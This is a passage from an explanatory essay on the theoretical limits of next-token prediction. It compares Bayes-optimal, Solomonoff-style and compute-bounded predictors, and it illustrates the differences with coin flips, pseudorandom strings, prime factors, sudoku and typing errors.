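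The theorem is about learning all sequences up to some complexity, so a short program can still learn particular sequences far more complex than itself. For example, a program that always predicts zero will learn a sequence of a million random bits followed by endless zeros, making about half a million mistakes on the random bits and none after them.

Legg also showed that once *n* is large enough, no one can prove that a particular program learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*, even though such programs exist. This holds for any consistent set of mathematical axioms rich enough to express the claim. He estimates that the limit on *n* would be around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of axioms and programming language.

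### Solomonoff's mixture

Putnam's argument shows that every computable learner has a weakness, but mixing in a predictor that lacks a particular weakness removes it with little extra loss elsewhere. An equal mixture of two predictors gives each document the average of their two probabilities. This average is at least half the better predictor's probability, so the mixture's total log loss is at most 1 bit higher, however long the document is. As the document goes on, Bayes' rule shifts the weight towards the predictor that is predicting better. If the starting weights are unequal, the extra loss is at most log₂(1/w) bits, where w is the better predictor's starting weight. In the earlier café example, one reasoner gave only a 10% chance to the café being a coffee house. If it is one, that reasoner will lose at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits more in total than somebody who knew from the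 start, over all the café's orders.

There is therefore no best computable learner. Any computable learner can be mixed equally with a program that predicts the sequence built to defeat it. On that sequence, the mixture saves about 1 bit per symbol compared with the original learner, and on every other sequence it loses at most 1 bit more in total. The mixture is also computable, so another sequence defeats it, and the same construction can be repeated without end.

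In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed combining all programs into one predictor. If a universal computer, which can run any program, is given coin flips as its program, Solomonoff's *M(x)* is the probability that the output begins with *x*. A particular 100-bit program comes up with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so shorter programs carry more weight. The predicted probability that a one follows *x* is *M(x1)* divided by *M(x)*. The predicted probabilities of zero and one can add up to less than 1, because the computer may produce *x* and then no further output.

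Suppose that a computable source *μ* generates the text, and let *K(μ)* be the length in bits of the shortest program for *μ*. Text written in tokens can be converted to bits, so the argument covers language too. Coin flips produce the shortest program with probability 2 to the power −*K(μ)*, and other programs can only add to the total. So, leaving out a constant that depends on the choice of universal computer,

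$$M(x)\;\ge\;2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x)\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad -\log_2 M(x)\;\le\;-\log_2\mu(x)+K(\mu)$$

The total excess loss is at most about *K(μ)* bits however long the text is, so the average excess loss per token approaches zero as the text grows. If the shortest program for the source had 10 million bits, the excess over ten trillion tokens would average at most about a millionth of a bit per token. *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* (Hutter, 2003) describes Solomonoff's central result as rapid convergence to the true probabilities for any computable source. Nobody knows *K(μ)* for human text, however, and if it were larger than the corpus, the bound would not be useful for that corpus.

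The same inequality holds with any computable predictor in place of *μ*. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, distinguishes two guarantees. The mixture converges to the truth if a computable source generates the data. It also does nearly as well as any given computable predictor on every individual sequence, even if no computable source generated the data. The second guarantee doesn't require text to have true probabilities, which is an advantage because there is much disagreement about what they would be.

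This definition also deals with the lookup table, which counts as perfect if the true distribution means frequencies in existing text. Solomonoff's mixture gives a table less weight the longer it is, and a table for a 1,000-token essay has to contain the essay. Unless the essay has a shorter description, the mixture's total loss on it is about as many bits as the table takes to store. A regularity that helps predict many essays is worth more than a stored essay because its description adds to the loss only once.

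### Why the mixture is not a program

Solomonoff's mixture loses only a bounded number of bits on every computable sequence. If the mixture were computable, the diagonal construction would produce a computable sequence on which its loss kept growing by about 1 bit per symbol. This would contradict the bound, so the mixture is not computable.

*M(x)* is a sum over programs, and calculating it exactly requires knowing which programs will ever produce an output that begins with *x*. Some programs will have run for a long time without doing so, and no general method can tell whether they eventually will. *M(x)* can still be approximated from below by running more programs for longer and adding the weight of each one that produces *x*. The estimate never falls, and it approaches the right value. But a prediction is the ratio of two such numbers. As these estimates improve, the ratio can rise or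 fall, and there is no way to know how far it is from its final value. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, proved that the predictions cannot be approximated from below in this way.

Sterkenburg points out that anyone who wants to run the approximation for long enough and use the result must decide when to stop. If a program makes that decision, the whole procedure is a computable predictor and the diagonal argument applies to it. If the decision is not computable, nobody has a method for making it.

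The ideal is also not unique, because each universal computer defines its own mixture. The standard answer is that the probabilities from any two mixtures differ by at most a constant factor. But Sterkenburg notes that for any given text, one can choose two universal computers whose mixtures give it probabilities that differ by as large a factor as one likes. On data from a computable source, two fixed mixtures come to agree in the long run. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) argues that defenders of the ideal cannot rely on this agreement while also saying that computable approximations are good enough, because two approximations need not come to agree.

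Solomonoff nevertheless called his theory "a kind of 'gold standard'" for systems that learn from data, and some researchers now apply it to language models. Wan and Mei (2025) make the connection in the title of *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, while *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects it in its own. But calling a transformer an approximation says little about how good it is, because Sterkenburg shows that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's mixture for a suitable universal computer and suitable limits on its running. The bound on total excess loss doesn't carry over either, since no program can satisfy it for every computable source. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* finds no general equivalence between transformers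 and Solomonoff's method, and notes that the convergence result doesn't automatically extend to transformers.

Evidence that neural networks favour simple patterns is more informative. Sterkenburg discusses an experiment in which networks with randomly chosen weights tended to compute functions with short descriptions, as measured by a common compression method. He accepts that the finding may help explain why trained networks work on new data, but he sees it as evidence about the assumptions built into those networks. The theory of universal prediction doesn't establish whether those assumptions suit human text, which depends on what the text is like.

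### Sequences beyond every program

The two ideals differ most sharply for the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's number Omega. Omega is the probability that a universal computer whose programs mark their own ends will eventually halt when fed coin flips. Once the computer is specified, every binary digit of Omega is fixed. A predictor that matches the true distribution would therefore give each correct digit a probability of 1 and have zero loss.

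No program can compute all the digits of Omega. Given the first 100 binary digits, one could run all programs in parallel, adding 2 to the power −*ℓ* to a total whenever a program of *ℓ* bits halted, until the total reached the value those digits give. Any program of up to 100 bits that was still running would never halt, because its contribution would push the total above Omega. In the same way, the first *n* digits would settle which programs of up to *n* bits halt, and no program can settle this for every *n*. Omega is also algorithmically random, so every computable predictor loses at least about 1 bit per digit in the long run, even though the conditional entropy is zero. Solomonoff's mixture does no better.

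This problem hardly ever arises in human text. Every document is finite, so some program contains all the digits of Omega that the document includes. If a mathematician proves what some of the digits are, a program can find the same proof by checking all possible proofs in order of length. Digits that nobody could work out can appear in text only as guesses, and a perfect predictor would have to predict the guesses.

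The more serious doubt is whether a computable process generates text at all. Sterkenburg calls the claim that nature is computable hard to evaluate, and quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature is not, to his knowledge, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson goes further and treats it as an open scientific question whether anyone could predict a human brain without destroying it, even by giving reliable probabilities. If nobody could, that would be a bigger problem for the notion of a true distribution than for the notion of a best program, because a finite table can hold uncomputable probabilities to any precision, but only if those probabilities exist. The guarantee that Solomonoff's mixture keeps up with every computable predictor would hold whether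 or not they exist.

The sequences behind the diagonal argument are also probably unlike anything people write. Legg proves that one short program learns every sequence whose first *n* bits some program can generate in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, once *n* is large enough. At 300 bits, 2ⁿ is larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A sequence that defeats Legg's program must therefore take more steps to generate than any physical process could carry out. His result covers only sequences without randomness and doesn't establish how soon the program learns them. The program is also unusable in practice, since predicting the 101st bit would take about 2²⁰² steps.

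## Perfect as the best within a limited amount of computing

The definitions based on the true distribution and on computer programs both ignore running time. Yudkowsky mentions that GPT-4 is limited to about 200 serial steps per token, which matters only if "perfect" means the best a predictor can do within such a limit.

A budget-optimal predictor is the best one possible within a given computing budget. If the budget limits the length of the program, at least one such predictor must exist, because there are fewer than 2ᴺ⁺¹ programs of up to *N* bits, and a finite set of programs always includes one with the lowest loss. The repeated mixing that rules out a best computable learner makes the program longer each time, so a length limit eventually stops the mixing.

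### Entropy relative to a family of predictors

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define the loss floor of a limited class as a kind of entropy. Let *Y* be the thing to predict, *X* the information available, and *V* the family of predictors that the budget allows. Then

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\;\mathbb E\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big]$$

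Here *f*[*X*](*Y*) is the probability that predictor *f* gives to the actual outcome after seeing *X*. The formula averages each predictor's log loss over the source and takes the lowest average that members of the family reach or approach. If *X* is the prefix and *Y* the next token, this is the irreducible loss for the family *V*. If *V* contains every possible predictor, this loss equals Shannon's conditional entropy.

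The value depends on the family as well as on the text. Suppose *X* is a string of 20 fair coin tosses, written as zeros and ones, and *Y* is whether the number of ones is odd or even. The string determines the answer, so the Shannon entropy of *Y* given *X* is zero. But suppose the family contains only predictors that give each position a weight, add up the weights of the positions holding a one, and convert the total into a probability. No single position carries any information about whether the count is even, and the best predictor in this family does no better than a coin toss, which gives an entropy of 1 bit.

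If someone counts the ones beforehand and passes on only "odd" or "even", the same family can get arbitrarily close to zero loss. Xu and colleagues define usable information as the amount by which *X* lowers the family's entropy, and here counting raised it from 0 bits to 1. In Shannon's theory, by contrast, no processing of *X* can increase its information about *Y*. Xu and colleagues' own example is encryption. Unlimited computing can recover a message from its RSA ciphertext, so the ciphertext has as much Shannon information about the message's topic as the message itself. The ciphertext is almost useless to an ordinary language model, and decrypting it creates usable information.

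Researchers estimate such quantities by training models. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, train one copy of a model on the real inputs and another on blank inputs, then compare their log losses on examples held back from training. They did this with four small language models, on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. BART-base extracted the most usable information from the sentences and GPT2-small the least. The estimates also fell when training went on too long, even though accuracy hardly changed. A trained model's expected loss can't be lower than the lowest its family can achieve, but it can be much higher, because training may not find the best member.

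### Bounded optimality

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian worked out the general form of this ideal in the 1990s, under the name bounded optimality. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program does at least as well on average, in a given class of environments, as any other program that could run on the same machine. The budget-optimal predictor is the case where the agent only predicts text, is scored by log loss, and runs on a machine whose limits are set by the computing budget.

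Russell and Subramanian's definition applies to whole programs instead of single decisions, so a budget-optimal predictor, unlike a Bayes-optimal one, can have a higher expected loss after many prefixes than another predictor with the same budget. Suppose a predictor has room for one more fact, and the text it predicts contains 1,000 questions about the capital of Australia and 50 about the capital of Burkina Faso. If knowing the answer saves 5 bits each time, storing "Canberra" saves 5,000 bits and storing "Ouagadougou" saves 250. The budget-optimal predictor stores "Canberra" and does worse on the Burkina Faso questions than a predictor that stores "Ouagadougou".

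The exact optimum also depends on details of the machine, such as how long a multiplication takes. Russell and Subramanian therefore proposed a second, looser standard. A program meets it if, on a machine some fixed number of times faster, it does as well as the best program on the original machine.

### What a budget has to fix

"The best within a limited amount of computing" is vague until we specify what is limited. A limit on program size alone excludes very little, since a few lines of code can factor any number by trial division if they have unlimited time. A limit on steps alone would let a predictor store the factors of every 600-digit number in a table and look them up quickly, though the table would have far more entries than there are atoms in the universe.

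Size and computing per token can also substitute for each other in practice. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) describes models that examine a few possible continuations before each prediction. On several tasks, they outperformed ordinary transformers with more parameters (the numbers a network learns).

Some operations can run at the same time, while others have to run one after another. Suppose a task is to square a number, keep the remainder after dividing by some large *N*, and repeat this a million times. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, and cryptographers believe that extra processors cannot speed this up much for anyone who doesn't know the factors of *N*. A network with 200 layers could do enough operations in total for such a task but not enough in sequence.

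This definition depends only on which predictors exist, not on whether training could find them with the available data and compute. Suppose a website publishes messages encrypted with a secret key, each followed by its plain text. A small program with the key built in can predict the plain text with little computation, so it falls within almost any limit on size and steps. But if the encryption is good, nobody could find that program by training on the website. Another option is to define the ideal as the best result a training procedure can reach with stated data and compute. The lowest achievable loss is then at least as high, usually higher, and closer to what laboratories can hope for. More data helps only gradually. Xu and colleagues find that the error in estimating usable information typically shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times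 the data.

The budget also has to specify whether the predictor may write out reasoning or use tools before giving a probability. In ordinary pretraining it may not, because it has to give probabilities for each token of someone else's text immediately. A deployed model can write notes first, and each token of notes adds another pass through all of its layers. With 200 layers and 1,000 tokens of notes, it could in principle carry out 200,000 steps in sequence. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) cites theoretical work showing that enough intermediate reasoning steps extend what transformers can express. If the model may call a calculator or run a program, the budget has to include the steps the tool takes, because otherwise the model could get around the limit by passing work to the tool.

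### Text that is easy to write and hard to predict

Predicting some texts takes far more computing than writing them, at least on assumptions that most cryptographers accept. This gap makes limits on computing matter more. Below, an "efficient" procedure is one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the text's length.

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) uses lines of the form "The prime factors of 49990139543 are ...", where the number is the product of two random primes. To write such a line, a program draws random numbers until it has two primes, multiplies them, and prints the product followed by the primes. A computer can do this in moments even for a 600-digit product, because about one in 700 numbers with 300 digits is prime and there are fast tests for primality.

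A next-token predictor receives the product first and must then predict its factors. If an efficient predictor had the right probabilities, anyone could factor a product *m* by giving it the prefix "The prime factors of *m* are" and letting it continue. Cao and Vempala assume that, for large enough primes, no efficient procedure can factor more than 1% of such products. The distribution of lines an efficient next-token model writes is therefore at least 0.99 away from the genuine distribution, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap, because almost all the genuine lines contain correct factors and almost none of the model's do.

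The same assumption sets a lower bound on log loss. Suppose a predictor's average loss on the factors, after it has read the product, is *L* bits. If it writes a continuation by drawing tokens from its own probabilities, it produces the right factors with an average probability of at least 2⁻ᴸ. Under the assumption, that probability cannot exceed 1%, so *L* is at least log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits. The Bayes-optimal predictor has zero loss on the factors, so this loss is due entirely to limited computing. Under the stronger assumption that no efficient procedure succeeds more than once in 2⁵⁰ attempts, the loss is at least 50 bits. The true minimum could be higher still, because a random 300-digit prime carries nearly 1,000 bits.

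The order of the text causes the difficulty. If the line gave the primes first and then their product, a predictor would only have to multiply. Both versions have the same entropy and content.

Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) proved more generally, in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, that a model limited to polynomial time for each next symbol cannot match a source whose next-symbol probabilities are too hard to compute in that time. Further training and more data don't remove this limit, and a larger model removes it only if its size grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the text.

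In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) build such a source by filtering. An efficient model writes a puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and an efficient check deletes every document whose solution is wrong. The remaining text contains only solvable puzzles. With an efficient predictor that had exactly the right probabilities, one could therefore tell whether any puzzle is solvable by checking whether its probability is above zero. For suitable puzzles, that would contradict P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose solutions are easy to check cannot be solved efficiently.

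This theorem rules out only an exact match, so a predictor's loss could still be only slightly higher than the ideal. It also applies only to predictors that must answer one token at a time. Kim and colleagues point out that drawing whole documents from the original model until one passes the check reproduces the filtered text exactly. This can take a very long time if few documents pass.

### Pseudoentropy

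Cryptographers use pseudoentropy to measure how much loss comes from limited computing. A source has pseudoentropy of at least *k* bits if some other source has *k* bits of true entropy and no efficient test can tell their outputs apart. The standard example is a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. If the seed has 128 bits and the string has a million, the string's true entropy is at most 128 bits, but its pseudoentropy is about a million.

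For prediction, the relevant version is next-block pseudoentropy, which measures how much entropy each next token can appear to have to an efficient observer who sees the real text before it, summed over all positions. It can differ from the pseudoentropy of the text as a whole, as the lines of factors show. Anyone can check a complete line by multiplying the primes, so it is easy to test whether a line is genuine, and the line as a whole has almost no more pseudoentropy than entropy. The gap appears only when the observer has read the product but not yet the primes.

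Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) show in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* that an efficient procedure can reproduce a source one token at a time, using only the text so far, with small error if and only if the source's next-block pseudoentropy is close to its true entropy. They measure the error as excess log loss over the whole text. Their result builds on work that Salil Vadhan and Colin Jia Zheng published in 2012.

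The size of the gap between pseudoentropy and entropy also determines the size of the excess loss. If the gap is 50 bits, every efficient procedure has an excess loss of nearly 50 bits or more, and some efficient procedure has one of about 50 bits. Next-block pseudoentropy is therefore, in effect, the loss floor for efficient predictors. This floor holds even for predictors designed with full knowledge of the source, so no training method can get an efficient predictor below it. However, the two halves of the theorem allow amounts of computation that differ by a polynomial factor, so the theorem doesn't give the floor for a particular network with, say, 200 layers.

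Arnon and colleagues require a procedure to draw the next token but not to state its probability. Any efficient predictor can draw tokens from its own probabilities, so their lower limit applies to predictors too.

A writer with private memory avoids the limit by choosing the primes, remembering them, printing the product and then copying out the primes. Its lines follow the true distribution exactly. But this doesn't make it good at predicting lines that somebody else wrote, because computing the probability of the next token from the visible text alone would require adding up the probabilities of all the primes that the writer might have had in memory. Lin and colleagues describe the same trade-off for language models with hidden variables, which can write efficiently but can't efficiently score a given text.

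Small amounts of memory don't help much either. Arnon and colleagues prove that a procedure without memory can imitate one with *k* bits of memory if it is roughly 2ᵏ times larger. That factor is about a million for 20 bits and about 3 × 10³⁸ for 128 bits.

Any efficient predictor yields a compressor about as good, but *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) uses pseudorandom strings to show that an efficient compressor may not yield an equally good efficient predictor. Its example source picks a random seed, stretches it into a pseudorandom string, and writes the string followed by the seed. A compressor that reads the whole document can store only the seed and recompute the string, which matches the true entropy exactly. A predictor reads from left to right, so it must predict the string before it sees the seed. With a seed of 1,000 bits and a string of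 3,000, the entropy is 1,000 bits, but an efficient predictor loses close to 3,000 bits on the string alone. That is about 2,000 bits above the entropy, or half the length of the document. The paper proves that efficient predictors are equivalent, within 2 bits per document, to efficient compressors that preserve alphabetical order, which the seed-storing compressor does not.

### What the hardness results assume

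The link between pseudoentropy and token-by-token writing needs no unproven assumption, but the claim that some easily written texts have a large gap does. How strong an assumption is needed depends on the result.

P ≠ NP is the weakest of these assumptions. It concerns the hardest cases of a problem, which is enough for Kim and colleagues' result about exact matching, but it leaves open whether typical cases are hard. Mazor and colleagues' result depends on the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical outputs. If such functions exist, then P ≠ NP, but nobody knows whether the converse holds. Cao and Vempala's result depends on one particular problem, factoring, being hard on average.

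Mazor and colleagues also prove a partial converse. Suppose there are no one-way functions, not even ones that are hard to invert only at infinitely many input lengths. Then an efficient compressor for a source that generates text efficiently can be turned into an efficient predictor that is almost as good. Arnon and colleagues call this assumption unreasonable because it would rule out cryptography.

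Most researchers accept these assumptions, but a large, reliable quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. Other candidate one-way functions have no known quantum attack.

The theorems hold for sufficiently long texts but give no specific length. An ordinary computer factors 49990139543 in well under a second. In 2020, researchers factored a 250-digit number using many machines, which together did the equivalent of about 2,700 years of computing on a single processor core. How many digits make factoring infeasible with a given amount of computing is a practical question that the theorems don't settle.

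### Where a limited budget goes

Kulveit describes the task of both brains and language models as "cognitive economy", meaning the allocation of limited computing to reduce prediction error. On this view, the best predictor won't necessarily use its computing on a hard token.

Suppose first that a predictor can divide a limited amount of computing among tokens in any way. If each further operation on a token reduces the loss by a smoothly diminishing amount, then in the best division the last operation on each token reduces the loss by the same number of bits. Otherwise, moving an operation to a token where it reduces the loss more would lower the total.

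For example, a predictor might have a billion operations to spare on a text with a million ordinary tokens and 20 hard ones. Using 1,000 operations on each ordinary token would save 0.001 bits per token, or 1,000 bits in total. Using 50 million on each hard token would save 10 bits per token, or 200 bits in total. The budget-optimal predictor would therefore use the spare operations on the ordinary tokens, because they are 50,000 times as common and the saving per hard token is only 10,000 times larger.

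A larger budget can change this. Suppose each further billion operations on the ordinary tokens saves half as much as the one before.

| Next billion operations | Saving on ordinary tokens (bits) | Saving on hard tokens (bits) | Better use |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 200 | Ordinary |
| Second | 500 | 200 | Ordinary |
| Third | 250 | 200 | Ordinary |
| Fourth | 125 | 200 | Hard |

The 200 bits on the hard tokens are irreducible for predictors limited to three billion operations or fewer, but not for those allowed four billion. The mix of text also matters. If the text had 120 hard tokens instead of 20, each needing the same computation and saving the same number of bits, they would save more in total but still only 200 bits per billion operations, so they would be no better a use of the first billion. Hard tokens would compete with ordinary tokens for the first billion only if each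 needed a fifth as much computation, for example because one calculation served several of them.

Real hard problems are often less divisible than this. Doing half the work of factoring a number may save almost nothing, so the predictor has to compare the computing needed for the whole problem with the whole saving. It also has to use some computing to detect that a token is hard before it can allocate more to it. Kulveit's objection to the example of the made-up words is similar, since working out the speaker's habits could take a great deal of computing and save only a few bits on a rare kind of sentence.

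### Equal computing for every token

A standard transformer sends every token through the same layers, so it cannot do more computing for tokens that are harder to predict. The computing per token does increase with the length of the prefix, because the network attends to more text. *Beyond Autoregression* cites studies that found some tokens much harder to learn than others, so this uniform treatment doesn't suit real text.

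In the example, giving 50 million operations to each of the 20 hard tokens would mean giving 50 million to each of the million ordinary tokens too, for a total of about 50 trillion operations instead of one billion. Saving 200 bits on the hard tokens would not justify that, so the larger network would be worthwhile only if the extra computing also saved enough bits on ordinary tokens.

Once the size of a network is fixed, its weights can hold only so many skills. A skill that helps only with rare hard tokens takes up weights that could have held one that is useful more often, so the earlier comparison between 1,000 bits and 200 bits also applies to how the weights are used. However, some work at each token adds no computing, because the network runs all its layers even though the first few may already predict a full stop with near certainty.

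Training can put some of that spare computing to use. At each layer, a transformer can read intermediate results from earlier positions in the text, so computation at easy tokens can help predict a later, harder one. In "The product of 347 and 86, which the clerk worked out on the back of an envelope, is", the network can calculate partial products at more than a dozen tokens between the numbers and the answer.

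A longer prefix helps only with work that can run in parallel. A layer can read only what lower layers produced at earlier positions, so when the model is reading text it didn't write, no chain of dependent steps can be longer than the number of layers. Writing out reasoning removes this limit, because each token the model writes comes from the top layer and goes back in at the bottom. The model can then also write more before a hard answer than before an easy one, which gives it back some control over how much computation each answer gets.

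## The same texts under the three definitions

For a page of coin flips, the lowest possible loss is exactly the same under all three definitions of "perfect". For a million bits from a good pseudorandom generator, it is 128 bits under two of the definitions and about a million bits under the other.

The limited-computing definition gives no figures until someone fixes a budget. Suppose the budget allows a program of up to ten trillion bits that takes up to 10¹⁵ steps per token, one after another if necessary, without written notes or tools. Suppose also that a heading identifies each text, and that the program can spend its whole budget on that text because it has nothing else to predict. The table gives the bits that remain on the whole passage after the heading. It leaves aside frequencies in existing text, which would make nearly every figure close to zero. An asterisk marks the rows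 that still depend on what "true distribution" means.

| Text | Bayes-optimal predictor | Best computable predictor | Budget-optimal predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 fair coin flips | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The first 1,000 decimal digits of pi | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A million bits generated from a random 128-bit seed | 128 | 128 | about 1,000,000 |
| The smaller prime factor of a 2,048-bit product, after the product | 0 | 0 | about 500 |
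| The solution of a newspaper sudoku, below the puzzle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A winning lottery draw, six numbers from 49 * | 23.7 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| The result of an experiment, after its method * | at least the measurement noise | the same | probably more |
| A typing error * | unknown | unknown | unknown |

The two middle columns agree wherever both have figures, because these passages are finite and a program can be built for each source. A program that had to learn the source from the text would do slightly worse. For pi, the total loss of Solomonoff's mixture would be at most about the length of a short program that computes the digits.

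### Coin flips, pi and the seeded string

Earlier coin flips carry no information about the next one, so the best any predictor can do is give heads and tails 1/2 each, for a loss of 1 bit per flip. A program that contained a particular sequence could predict it perfectly, but someone would have to write the program before the flips, and it would almost always be about as long as the sequence. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) shows this by counting. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences of 1,000 flips and at most about 2⁹⁹⁰ programs of up to 990 bits, so those programs can produce at most about one sequence in 1,000.

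The digits of pi look just as patternless. A predictor that only counted how often each digit appears would lose about 3.32 bits per digit, or 3,322 bits on the page. But a short program can compute the digits, and even storing all thousand would use a negligible fraction of ten trillion bits.

The seeded string falls between these two cases. The generator is public and only the seed is secret, so the Bayes-optimal predictor starts with 2¹²⁸ candidate seeds, each of which determines one string. Each bit of text eliminates about half of the remaining candidates, so the predictor has a loss of about 1 bit on each of the first 128 bits or so. By then only one candidate is left, and the predictor knows the rest of the string with certainty. A program with unlimited time can do the same.

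The budget-optimal predictor cannot search that many seeds. It gets 10²¹ steps over a million tokens, so even if testing a seed took one step, it would cover only about one seed in 3 × 10¹⁷. A method cleverer than search would break the generator, but cryptographers choose generators for which nobody knows such a method. Finzi and colleagues cite Andrew Yao's 1982 result that a string passes every efficient test for randomness exactly when no efficient predictor can guess its next bit noticeably better than chance. So with a good generator, the budget-optimal predictor has a loss of about 1 bit on every bit.

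The million-bit loss depends on the quality of the generator. Python's default generator, the Mersenne Twister, is not meant for cryptography. Anyone who sees 624 consecutive 32-bit outputs can work out its internal state and predict everything that follows, so a predictor within the budget would lose at most about 20,000 bits on a million bits from it.

The order of the text matters here, as it does for factors. If the seed comes before the string, as it often does in programming tutorials, the budget-optimal predictor has a loss of 128 bits on the seed and zero on the string.

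### The prime factor

Texts like the one in the prime-factor row exist. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* points out that there must be explanations of RSA encryption online with worked examples, which a truly perfect predictor would have to complete. A 2,048-bit product has two prime factors of about 1,024 bits each, and there are about 2¹⁰¹³ primes of that length. The Bayes-optimal predictor has zero loss on the smaller factor, while a predictor that could not use the product would have a loss of about 1,000 bits.

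The last column has about 500 bits instead of 1,000 because the predictor sees the true digits of the factor as the text goes on, even though nobody can factor such a number within the budget. In 1996 the cryptographer Don Coppersmith published an efficient way to factor a product for anyone who already has the leading half of one prime's digits. A predictor that has read about 512 bits of the factor can run his method and predict the other half with certainty. The 500 bits come from the leading half, where nobody knows a feasible way to do much better than chance. Unlike the 128 bits for the seed, this figure is not a theorem and depends on the current state of factoring methods.

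Cryptographers have several measures of how random something looks to a limited observer, and they give different results for this factor. *Condensed Unpredictability* (2015) separates being hard to guess from being indistinguishable, by any feasible test, from a high-entropy variable. The seeded string has both properties. The prime factor as a whole is only hard to guess, because one division is enough to check a candidate. The paper adds that any such computational entropy can fall as the observer gets more computing power. The usual estimate for factoring a 2,048-bit number is around 2¹¹² steps, and if the observer could take that many steps to predict the first token of the factor, the 500 bits would disappear.

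### The sudoku

A proper sudoku has exactly one solution, and an ordinary computer finds it in a fraction of a second, so all three figures are zero. There are about 6.7 × 10²¹ completed sudoku grids, so a predictor that used the rules but not the clues could give them all equal probability and lose 72.5 bits.

A transformer that must fill in the first empty square after one pass through its layers can take far fewer than 10¹⁵ consecutive steps. It would probably lose some bits on a difficult puzzle, mostly near the top of the solution, because each correct number already in the text is another clue. If P ≠ NP, much larger grids would cause some loss even with 10¹⁵ steps. If the puzzle is a riddle with several good answers, some loss remains even with unlimited computing, because the predictor can't determine which answer the setter had in mind.

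### Rows that depend on the true distribution

Before a lottery draw, every predictor has the same 23.7 bits of uncertainty about the winning combination. The balls tumble chaotically, and Finzi and colleagues cite chaotic systems as cases where an observer cannot follow the exact state but can still learn the odds. After the draw, the physical chance of the winning combination is 1, but a predictor whose prefix doesn't report the result still loses 23.7 bits on average. If the source is one particular past draw instead of draws in general, a program can store the six numbers in 24 bits and lose nothing in any column. The 23.7 in the table therefore applies to a text about a draw that hasn't happened when the prefix ends.

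The loss on the experiment is harder to determine. Suppose a paper describes how a chemist measured the melting point of a new compound to the nearest degree. If a random process generates the documents and the laws of chemistry are the same in every possible document, the true probabilities already reflect the compound's melting point. The loss on the reading then comes only from measurement noise, for example 1.6 bits if the reading is equally likely to be right, one degree high or one degree low. If the true probability is instead the credence of a reasoner who is unsure of the chemistry, the expected loss is larger, for example 4.3 bits if the reasoner thinks 20 readings are equally likely. Both numbers are invented for illustration and don't belong in the table. Limited computing probably adds to the loss, because physicists know the equations that govern molecules but can't solve them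 exactly for large ones.

Typing errors are even harder to predict. Suppose a typist gets one word in 200 wrong, and each error is equally likely to be any of 20 misspellings. A predictor that knows only these rates has a loss of about 12 bits on each error and about 0.07 bits per word on average. A longer record of the typist's habits would lower both figures, but nobody knows by how much.

The typist's errors may not have true probabilities, in which case their Bayes-optimal predictor isn't defined. Forecasters can arguably give well-calibrated odds for the weather despite its chaos, but Aaronson leaves open whether anyone could do the same for a human brain.

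### Chance, missing information and computation

The loss of a Bayes-optimal predictor is partly chance and partly missing information, meaning facts that the prefix leaves out. A limited budget adds a third source of loss, computation, which more steps or a larger program would remove with no change to the prefix. If *V* is the set of predictors within the budget, and *X*, *h* and *Z* are again the next token, the prefix and the unstated facts, the floor for those predictors is

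$$H_{\mathcal V}(X\mid h)=\underbrace{H(X\mid h,Z)}_{\text{chance}}+\underbrace{I(X;Z\mid h)}_{\text{missing information}}+\underbrace{H_{\mathcal V}(X\mid h)-H(X\mid h)}_{\text{computation}}$$

If "perfect" means matching the true distribution, the only irreducible errors come from chance and missing information. The same is true if it means predicting as well as any program could, at least for a source that a program can calculate. If it means predicting as well as possible within a computing budget, errors from limited computation are irreducible too.

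The 1,000 bits on the coin flips are all chance, and the 500 on the prime factor are all computation. If *Z* includes the seed, 128 of the seeded string's bits are missing information and the remaining 999,872 or so are computation. The lottery's 23.7 bits are chance before the draw and missing information after it. The experiment probably involves all three, in unknown proportions.

A predictor's accuracy cannot separate these sources, because the best feasible guess is right half the time both on a coin flip and on a bit from a good generator. The gap between pseudoentropy and true entropy does separate computation from the other two. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (Hu and Vadhan, 2025) discusses a version of that result for a single token. The gap is 1 bit for a late bit of the seeded string and 0 bits for a coin flip, so the flip is easy to predict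 in this sense, although nobody can guess it better than chance.

They also show that, if the computing limits on the predictor and the test are set carefully, the best efficient prediction is essentially the most random distribution that no efficient test can distinguish from the real token's. The budget-optimal predictor should therefore assign probability 1/2 to each value of a pseudorandom bit, as it would for a fair coin, so its output doesn't show which of the two it is predicting.

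### A small mixed corpus

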